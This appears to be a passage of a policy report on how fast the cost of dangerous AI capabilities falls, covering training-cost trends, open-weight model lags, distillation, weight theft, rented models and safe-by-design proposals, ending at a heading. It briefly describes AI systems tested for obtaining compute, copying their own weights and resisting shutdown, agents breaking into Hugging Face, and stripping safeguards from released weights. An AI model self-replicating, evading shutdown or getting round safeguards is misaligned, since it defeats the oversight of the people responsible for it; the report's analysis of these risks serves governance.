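GPT-4 reportedly cost $100 million or more to train, so $100 million is a reasonable starting point. A great many companies can afford to spend $1 million.

| Source of the estimate | r | Wait from $100 million to $1 million | Wait if chips also improve 1.3 times a year |
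|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips only | 1.3 | – | 17.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 4.2 years | 3.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 2.6 years | 2.2 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

The size of the budget has a limited effect on the wait because only its logarithm enters the formula. At r = 3, somebody with $100,000 waits 6.3 years, about two years longer than somebody with $1 million. At r = 16, the difference is ten months. The uncertainty about r has a larger effect. Across MIRI's interval of 2 to 200, the wait with $1 million ranges from 6.6 years down to ten months.

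The formula assumes that the whole bill shrinks at the same rate. Better algorithms do little to reduce salaries or the price of specialist data. If an amount F of the total stays constant, the wait becomes:

T = ln((C − F)/(B − F)) ÷ ln(r)

At r = 3, a group with a $1 million budget waits 4.2 years if it pays only for computing. A fixed cost of $500,000 for staff and data lengthens the wait to 4.8 years, and a fixed cost of $900,000 lengthens it to 6.3. If staff and data cost $1 million or more, the budget is never enough, however cheap computing becomes. Fixed costs of this size hardly affect a government programme, but they could keep a small group out for a long time.

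The largest training runs are getting more expensive even as the cost of matching older capabilities falls. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year, the computing cost of these runs grows nearly fourfold a year.

The growth has not been smooth. The same report notes that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI's essay observes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Leading developers also benefit from better methods, and sometimes use them to make training runs cheaper.

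### Models that matched older ones

Trend lines depend on statistical assumptions, so it helps to look at direct attempts to match a known result. In the cleanest case, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, trained a series of published image-recognition designs and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. That rate, measured under controlled conditions, is slower than any of the estimates for language models in the table.

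For language models, the early comparison is GPT-3, which cost $4.6 million to train in 2020, according to a widely quoted outside estimate. Two years later MosaicML, a company that sold training services, claimed that it could deliver the same quality for about a tenth of that. That would mean the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year, including the effect of cheaper chips. Both figures cover only the computing for one successful run, not the staff, the data or the failed runs.

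Epoch AI's essay makes a later comparison, between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b scored far higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Using the relation between compute and test scores in OpenAI's earlier models, the essay calculates that training efficiency improved 2 to 5 times a year. The comparison measures only compute. OpenAI had much stronger models by 2025, and a commenter on MIRI's post raised the possibility that it used them to train the small one. An outsider with the same chips but no such model might have done worse.

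DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 scaled back to comply with US export rules. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to the widely reported $5.576 million. Comparing this with the reported cost of GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, suggests that the cost fell by a factor of about 5 per year, though the two figures may not cover the same expenses.

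Josephson compares DeepSeek's model with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took eleven times as many GPU hours to train, 30.84 million, on the more powerful H100. DeepSeek saved compute mainly through the model's design. It used a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network, along with a more compact way of storing context and lower-precision arithmetic. If Meta's model was as inefficient as MIRI's critic supposed, the elevenfold ratio overstates DeepSeek's efficiency.

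DeepSeek's headline figure excludes the cost of staff, data, research and trial runs. Data has become expensive. According to Epoch AI's essay, Surge AI, which supplies training data to labs, had revenue of over $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs.

Help from a stronger model can change the compute needed to reach a capability more than anything else on the list. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the ability of Google's language model BERT and needed only 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Only those who already had access to BERT got that saving, since anyone who had to train BERT first would have needed 3% more compute in total than for BERT alone.

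Training a small language model is now cheap enough to treat as an experiment. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with published recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Their largest runs each used 10¹⁹ operations, which would take an H100 at 40% of its peak speed about seven hours and cost about $14 at the same rental price. These models can answer fairly easy multiple-choice questions, but they don't match GPT-4. The $14 also excludes the many runs it took to find good settings, which a beginner would have to repeat or copy.

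Distributed training spreads one run over many small clusters that exchange results over ordinary network connections. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, treats it as one of the main ways to train a dangerous model on unmonitored hardware. The run still takes a lot of compute, which somebody has to pay for. But if the technique works at that scale, LeCun's criminals could split their 2,000 hidden GPUs into groups of a few dozen in many places.

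### Methods that pay off only at large scale

All the yearly rates so far assume that an improvement cuts costs by the same proportion for small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it fails. If they are right, small developers have gained much less from better methods than the averages suggest.

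The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain by removing improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, those they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual savings. Adding generous estimates from the literature for untested improvements still left the total below 100 times.

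To find the rest, they compared two designs at several sizes. The older one, the LSTM, reads text one token at a time. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, relates all the tokens in a passage to one another and underlies nearly all current language models. To reach an easy target for text prediction, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. The gap grew because added compute improved the Transformer more than it did the LSTM.

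If these lines are extended to the compute levels of 2023, the switch to Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, contributes a further factor of 3.7 at that level, and all other changes contribute about 2.6. The product is roughly 3,400, which is within a factor of seven of the older estimate. Measured logarithmically, 88% of the gain came from Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, the two changes whose benefits depend on scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 expected from faster chips under Moore's law.

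Patel and Han's experiment supports the same conclusion. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better recipes and better text together reduced the compute needed by only 1.57 times a year. At a rate that low, the cost of reaching the same capability would take ten years to fall from $100 million to $1 million, or six and a half with cheaper chips. Most of the gain came from better text collections, which on their own reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 over the period, compared with 3.7 for better models. Patel and Han caution that careful filtering may matter less for large models, and that new designs mainly helped by making very large runs possible.

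These results are a limited guide to the cost barrier. Gundlach and colleagues ran their LSTMs at up to about 10¹⁷ operations and extended the lines by five orders of magnitude to reach 2023, an extrapolation Epoch AI's essay calls heroic. The experiments also left out post-training, the source of much of the recent progress.

More importantly, the budgets in question buy far more compute than the experiments used. At $2 per chip-hour and the same 40% of peak speed, $1 million buys about 7 × 10²³ operations. That is more than twice the compute of GPT-3 and over fifty times the level that Gundlach and colleagues used to represent 2023. A company with $1 million can therefore get most of the gains from Transformers and Chinchilla scaling. The very slow rates apply to the end of the cost decline, where a capability that costs a few thousand dollars becomes cheap enough for a hobbyist.

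Future methods may require more compute than current ones before they help. An improvement that works only above 10²⁶ operations would help the largest laboratories but not a company with $1 million. The frontier would then pull ahead while older capabilities got cheaper more slowly than in the past. We can't tell from past rates whether this will happen, because those rates depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger modern models appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year when measured against LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage when measured against ordinary Transformers.

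Josephson adds that large budgets help people find such methods. He and his colleagues tested several improvements on a model of 165 million weights. Three that work at any size gave a combined 3.5-fold saving, whereas he estimates that the Transformer gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. Multi-query attention, a technique that saves memory, gave no training benefit on the small model but is now common in large ones, so a small laboratory could easily have tried it and discarded it. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up AI research, replies that scientists can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the biggest runs. Josephson partly agrees but points out that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s.

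A developer that wants to lead has to discover new methods. One that only wants to reproduce last year's capability can read about methods that a large laboratory has already tested, if the laboratory publishes them or somebody leaks them. So the export controls that Josephson expects to slow the discovery of new methods would do less to stop a country from using old ones.

### What it costs to use the capability

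AI services charge per token, and according to the submission to the US Senate Commerce Committee, the price per token for a given level of capability has fallen by about 90% a year. But the cost of a whole task is the price per token times the number of tokens per attempt times the number of attempts.

Suppose the price of tokens drops from $10 to $1 per million. An older model that answered in 2,000 tokens cost two cents per question. A newer one that reasons through 100,000 tokens before it answers costs ten cents, five times as much, although each token is ten times cheaper. If the older model could already do the task, the user has no reason to pay for the reasoning. For tasks that only the newer model can do, the user can't predict the bill from the token price alone.

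Gundlach and colleagues found in *Price of Progress* (November 2025) that the cost of reaching any fixed benchmark score was falling, while running benchmarks on frontier models was becoming more expensive. In August 2026, Zhu found that the price per completed task does not clearly follow the price per token.

Reasoning models have also moved costs from training to use. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the first of them improved results on some mathematics and science tests as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. But these models write longer answers, which cost more to produce. Some of the apparent fall in the cost of training a capability is therefore offset by a higher cost each time somebody uses it. MIRI's critic made this point about the 16-to-60 range, which counts only training compute.

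Someone who copies a trained model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay to run it. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. He adds that if a model becomes dangerous only when it runs for a very long time, the necessary compute may exist only in large clusters, which governments can monitor more easily.

As an invented example, suppose that designing a weapon takes a model 10,000 chip-hours per attempt and that one attempt in a hundred succeeds. At $2 per chip-hour, each attempt costs $20,000 and a hundred cost $2 million. Finishing them within a week would take about 6,000 chips, which any cloud provider would notice. A group willing to wait just under two years could make the same hundred attempts with 60 chips.

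Better chips and more efficient models reduce this cost too. If it fell threefold a year, the $2 million would shrink to $20,000 in 4.2 years, so heavy use at run time delays access just as expensive training does. Many harmful tasks may not need much computing anyway. In the exchange under MIRI's post, the critic agreed that the tasks today's models perform cost very little in absolute terms, and that if any of them were catastrophically risky, the price of running the model would not stop anyone.

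## How models reach people who did not pay to build them

Most people who use a capable AI model paid nothing to train it. They download weights that the developer has published, or they rent time on somebody else's copy. A company can also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, and a thief can steal the weights. All four routes weaken the premise that nobody can get a dangerous system without paying to train it, but they give different kinds of access. Downloading or stealing the weights gives someone a complete copy to keep. Distillation produces a partial imitation, and a rented model stays under its host's control.

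### Published weights

The developer of an open-weight model pays for the training and then lets anyone download the result without sharing that cost. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% of an H100's peak speed, the final training run would have cost about $8 million. GPT-5 came out nearly six months earlier and scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5's training, which it marks as speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or about $93 million on the same assumptions.

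According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models total around 1 terabyte, which a one-gigabit connection can download in a little over two hours. Moonshot has also published the 2.8 trillion weights of its later model, Kimi K3, TechInformed reported. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes and need at least 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting twenty such GPUs at $2 an hour each costs $40 an hour. Few hobbyists own that much hardware, but a small company or a criminal gang could afford to rent it.

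The developer can close this route only by not publishing the weights. After release, it permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban customers, improve its filters or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training.

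Licences do little to change this. TechInformed reports that some businesses that sell access to Kimi K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot, while internal use is exempt from that condition. An established cloud company will probably comply, but a criminal who runs the model privately can avoid dealing with Moonshot without breaking the licence.

Governments could act before release, but the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk does not so far cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If so, the framework leaves out models that, unlike closed ones, cannot be withdrawn after release.

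### How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones

Estimates of the lag run from about three months to seven, depending on what the tests cover.

| What the tests cover | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks combined | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Many benchmarks combined | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
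| Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | just under 7 months |
| Cyber benchmarks combined | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |

The first estimate comes from Epoch AI, which combined many benchmarks into a single score for each model. For each day from January 1 to May 28 in the 2026 update, its researchers found the open-weight model with the highest score so far. They then found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that model, and counted the days between the two dates. The average gap was four months.

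The estimated lag depends heavily on what "significantly" means. The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples, even if it lost in the rest. When they instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

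The lag also changes from day to day. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. On April 23, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2. The measured lag drops when a strong open model appears, then grows by a day every day until the next one. An average over five months therefore depends on a handful of releases, and the increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling behind.

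AISI ran a narrower test, giving models 70 short computer security tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and reverse engineering, with five attempts at each. Someone with a technical background and little security experience could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest required ten years in the field. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

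The longer test was a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The simulated networks also have no defenders. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap has narrowed on its measure.

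AISI warns readers not to draw inferences about other capabilities from these results, and results elsewhere support the warning. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, puts the lag at about seven months for reasoning about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture. It also gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, using a different set of tests from AISI's. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older on a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis. None of these tests measured the ability to design a pathogen, so we can't infer the lag for that capability from them.

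Two biases make open models look closer to closed models than they are. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. Leading closed laboratories also keep some of their best models to themselves, and Epoch AI can only score models with enough public results. AISI's tests are slightly biased in the other direction, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

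### A lag of four months does not mean a wait of four months

These lags measure the age of the closed model that today's best open model matches. The wait until an open model matches today's best closed model could be longer or shorter. AISI makes this point about two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had recorded. GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from February, before those jumps, so its four-month lag does not predict when an open model will reproduce them.

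An early test came in July, three months after the jumps, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

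The difference was starker on a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest models developed attacks that let them run any program on the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. CAISI had earlier also judged GLM-5.2 to be significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models, though probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release.

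However, these comparisons overstate a closed model's advantage for misuse. The two institutes tested the US models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capability, but ordinary customers get versions with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack the network. A criminal may therefore get more done with a weaker model that cooperates than with a stronger one that refuses.

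### Frontier performance on a gaming card

The biggest open models need a rack of GPUs, but smaller ones run on gaming hardware. In the latest version of its work on this, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single high-end gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best performance in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier.

The researchers first worked out the largest model that would fit on Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has about 29.8 gibibytes of memory. They set aside 6.6 for keeping track of 8,000 tokens of text and 2 for other overheads, which leaves 21.2 for the weights. A compressed model uses about 0.54 bytes per weight, so the card holds roughly 40 billion weights. They then fitted one trend line to the best open models below that size and another to the best models of any kind, and measured the average distance between the two.

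The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index and just over seven months on two exams of academic knowledge and reasoning. It was 12.4 months on LMArena, where people compare two answers and vote for the better one. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer than the lag in test scores. The longer lag on LMArena is consistent with that, although voters also reward style.

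Long reasoning tightens the limit. Some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens per answer, and keeping track of that much text takes about 15 gibibytes. That leaves only 12.8 gibibytes for the weights, enough for a model of about 25 billion parameters. Several of the strongest models in the comparison had around 32 billion parameters and would not fit without further compression.

The newest open models have also grown much larger. Kimi K3 is about seventy times too large for the gaming card, so the card's owner can run only a much weaker model than the best one available for download. But no provider sees what the owner does with the model, and after buying the card, the owner pays only for electricity.

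### Learning from a stronger model's answers

A company can learn from a closed model by distillation, even without access to its weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the technique widely used and legitimate, and laboratories routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

The same statement, published on February 23, accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Anthropic's model Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic claims that they generated over 16 million exchanges through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaking its terms of service and regional access restrictions. Fortune (2026) discussed the unclear line between such conduct and standard industry practice. When TechInformed published its report, none of the three companies had responded publicly or answered requests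 for comment.

The numbers come from Anthropic, as the press reports say. Anthropic is best placed to count suspicious accounts on its own service, but it also competes with the firms it accuses. Even an exact count would not show how much the exchanges improved the other companies' models. Those companies have skilled researchers, and a model trained partly on Claude's answers might have done nearly as well without those answers.

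If the claimed numbers are right, collecting the answers could be cheap. If an average answer ran to 2,000 tokens and cost $20 per million tokens (both invented figures), 16 million answers would cost $640,000. By comparison, the final training run of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, would have cost about $46 million, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its compute and the assumptions used above. The follower also has to train its own model, which may cost millions, so almost no one except companies with a research team can take this route.

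The developer of the hosted model can close accounts, limit access by region and watch for unusual patterns of use. But 16 million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 per account, and an honest programmer could generate as many in a busy month. To shut out every imitator, the developer would have to turn away many paying customers, and it still couldn't take back the answers it had already sold.

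DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their leading models. If Anthropic's accusation is right, these two companies acquired some of Claude's abilities, and anyone who downloaded their models then got those abilities for free. In that case, Anthropic's decision not to publish Claude's weights would have delayed the spread of those abilities but not prevented it.

Distillation probably copies some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this unevenness may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse than the US models at developing exploits. This is speculation, and the assessment by UK AISI and CAISI does not mention it. But it is plausible, because a hosted model with working safeguards refuses to write dangerous exploits, so an imitator collects few examples of them. If that is what happened, the safeguards on a closed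 model also slow the spread of the abilities they cover.

### Stolen copies, and copies nobody can account for

A thief gets the whole model and pays only for the theft and the chips to run it. The theft might take an intelligence service years of work, or it might cost nothing, as when Meta's first LLaMA model leaked. Before a theft, the developer's security is the only protection.

Whether further spread can be stopped depends on who has the weights. Barnett thinks the authorities might be able to stop it if only a limited group holds them, although verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, stopping its spread is close to hopeless. A state that has stolen a valuable model has reason to keep it to itself, so a theft may add only one holder rather than the thousands that publication adds, though that holder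 may be the government the developer most wanted to keep out.

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of GPUs, but running it takes only a few. To prevent the training of a dangerous model, a government can focus on large data centres, which hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. To stop people from running existing copies, it would have to find small clusters as well. The chips from one 100,000-GPU data centre, divided into groups of 20, could run copies in 5,000 separate places.

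Barnett therefore argues that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, and that containing them afterwards may be prohibitively difficult. He does not consider today's models catastrophically dangerous, and his proposed controls would let people keep using them. He also notes that current methods sharply separate training a model from running it, and that this separation might become less clear.

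Deleting a dangerous model would not guarantee that every copy was gone either. Training normally spreads many copies of the weights over different machines, and the developer saves intermediate versions. A company could delete every one of them and still be unable to prove it to a rival government, because inspectors cannot detect a hidden copy by examining the ones they can see. Even a complete, tamper-proof log of the training might not prove deletion, since someone could have extracted the weights without the log recording it. The developer could do this more easily than any outsider, and would have a motive if the model was valuable. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

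This complicates agreements between states. Suppose two governments discover that a company in one of their countries has trained a model that both consider too dangerous to use. That company's government orders the model deleted, and the company honestly complies. The other government still has to plan for the possibility that a copy survives, so it may want to keep or build a model of its own. Barnett proposes monitoring the developer's computers from then on, but someone might have taken a copy before the monitoring started.

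A model might one day also spread by copying itself, without anybody stealing or publishing it. Researchers already test whether AI systems can obtain computing power, copy their own weights to new servers and adapt when someone tries to shut them down. Barnett expects that some systems with these abilities could spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm. He cites a RAND report that considered stopping a dangerous one by shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, but he doubts that even these drastic measures would be certain to work.

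### Renting somebody else's copy

People who rent a model pay a fee for each token and don't need the weights or their own chips. In AISI's comparison, each attempt at a simulated network attack could use up to 100 million tokens. A full attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The cheapest model did not get as far as the others, so it is fairer to compare costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. On those tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may vary.

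One company controls access to a closed model, so it can ban a customer or, as Anthropic did in June 2026, switch a model off for everyone. Any firm with enough chips can host an open-weight model, so a customer who loses access at one host can try another or rent chips and run a private copy. To cut off access, a government would have to persuade every host in every country, and that still wouldn't stop people from running private copies.

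At these prices, a capable open model is cheap to misuse. In a test reported in late October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. The model developed the attacks from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached the browser's users. A criminal could rent or download the same model.

Cheap access does not always lead to use. DeepSeek's R1 caused a sensation in January 2025, yet according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, nobody used it for economically valuable work. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 different, because these models can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. R1's benchmark scores had also suggested that it was close to the frontier, so a model can score well and still have very little practical effect.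 This is some comfort about misuse, since criminals also want tools that work, but less so where one competent user would be enough to cause a disaster.

### Whether developers will keep publishing

The lag of open-weight models depends on companies choosing to give their models away, so it is a poor measure of what it would cost an outsider to reach the same level alone. In 2026 the leading open models have come mostly from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. If all three stopped publishing, the measured lag would start to grow even if training costs stayed the same.

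Some developers have become more selective about which models' weights they publish. Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 models in 2023, but Epoch AI's data list its Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through the company's own service. Alibaba published a model with 235 billion weights in July 2025 but kept the much larger Qwen3-Max, released that September, on its own servers, and did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus in spring 2026. Moonshot, however, still released Kimi K3 after two governments had reported publicly that its safeguards did not prevent offensive cyber operations.

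A company that sells access to its best model has a reason not to let rivals host it for less. Moonshot's licence, which provides for separate agreements with some hosting businesses, looks like an attempt to publish the weights while keeping some of the income from selling access. A company that is behind gains more from publishing, because free weights attract users who would otherwise go to the leader. This reason to publish weakens if the company catches up.

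Some people also defend open models on security grounds. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Delangue's argument is strongest for organisations like his own, which have engineers who can deploy a new model during an attack.

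A decision to stop publishing weights would affect only future models. People who have already downloaded Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 could keep running and fine-tuning them. How soon people without access to newer models could get one as capable would depend on how much it costs to train one and how well the companies that stopped publishing guarded their weights.

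## What safe-by-design systems cost, and whom they bind

Developers mostly make a model safer by trying to provoke bad behaviour in tests, correcting what they find and adding filters to catch the rest. Users got past ChatGPT's restrictions within a day of its release, despite months of testing, according to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). Testing can miss failures that nobody thought to look for. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can also remove the safeguards in them.

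A safe-by-design system would be safe because of how engineers built it, ideally with a proof or a calculated limit on the chance of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to a change in civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a deeper theory of structures, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Nobody has built a general-purpose AI system to that standard, so its price is unknown, but the proposals and some smaller verified systems give an idea of what it would involve.

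### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a framework, Guaranteed Safe AI, that adds three components to an AI system. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to prove that the effects of what the AI proposes meet the specification, or to set an upper limit on the chance that they don't. The AI can remain a black box because nothing it proposes takes effect until the verifier approves it.

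One example is a service that makes DNA to order. The specification requires the service to reject any sequence that someone could use to produce a pathogen or a toxic chemical. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. For each order, the AI has to show that the risk stays below a conservative limit.

The framework grades each component by how much safety it would give. A world model might be a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, a set of causal models that experts have fully audited, or something derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers have eleven grades, starting with no guarantee and ad hoc tests, and only the top three would give a strong guarantee. At the lowest of those three, engineers can stop the verifier after a finite time and calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

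Every such guarantee depends on the world model being right. Suppose a proof shows that a plan of n steps meets the specification, but the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The plan then meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99% for 10,000 steps but 37% for a million. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period and monitoring whether events still fit the model. They would also keep a trustworthy backup controller ready, since a self-driving car can't simply switch itself off in traffic.

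The specification may also be wrong. "Never give harmful advice," for example, has no agreed formal meaning. Engineers can substitute a measurable standard, but a capable system may find ways to meet it and still do harm. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that writing them down lets a regulator challenge them.

### Software that carries its own proof

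The year before, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had proposed something more ambitious in *Provably safe systems*. They want powerful AI to consist of proof-carrying code, meaning programs that come with a proof that they will follow stated rules. The computer checks the proof first and runs the program only if the proof passes.

The safe-by-design approach relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. One program that can check any proof in standard mathematics is only 300 lines long. Finding a proof means searching a space that grows exponentially with the proof's length, but splitting the proof into parts greatly reduces the search. If each step is a choice between two symbols, there are about 1.1 trillion candidates for a 40-step proof, but only about 2.1 million in total for two separate 20-step proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to get good at this kind of search, much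 as it did at chess and Go.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect the finished programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, because the inner workings of a language model look too messy to verify. A network would first learn how to do a task. Then it, or another AI that can inspect it, would rewrite the method as code with a proof attached. They see no reason for that code to run more slowly than the network, and think it may run faster. If they are right, verified AI would cost more to develop but no more to use. But they concede that translating a network's knowledge into code may require an AI as capable as the ones they hope to control.

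The proof shows only that the program follows the rules it was checked against. If an owner wants an AI that never lies or invents a bioweapon, someone first has to define lying and bioweapons in formal terms. Tegmark and Omohundro would have humans write these definitions, with help from AI.

### A system that answers questions but does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that forms theories to explain data and answers questions about them, but has no goals. People could use it for research, including research into building even smarter AI more safely.

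If a system were rewarded whenever its predictions came true, it could learn to make predictions that people then fulfil. To remove any incentive to influence readers, Bengio and colleagues would use a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world, and would restrict users to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody ever read the answer.

These measures reduce the risk that goal-seeking behaviour emerges but are not proven to eliminate it. Their effectiveness also depends on how people use the system, since someone could try to turn a Scientist AI into an agent, as Auto-GPT did with ChatGPT.

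The main drawback of making a system safe this way is that it becomes less useful. Many customers want software that does the work, and a system that only answers questions leaves the work to them. A company that sells agents will therefore have an advantage over one that sells a Scientist AI, even if the two systems cost the same to train.

### Britain's programme changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest practical test of these ideas involving people who proposed them. David Dalrymple started the programme, Safeguarded AI, in 2024. It was meant to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks the AI's outputs.

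The programme has since dropped part of that plan. Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) that he would probably not have selected any team for its machine-learning phase, because he expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the required capabilities soon. ARIA cancelled the phase and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple later became an adviser to the programme, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

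In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme, which she now directs, will instead try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. This is a significant retreat from the hope that a good safe design will solve the problem for everyone, because other developers would have to adopt the design, and the programme no longer relies on their agreeing to do so.

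### What a proof costs
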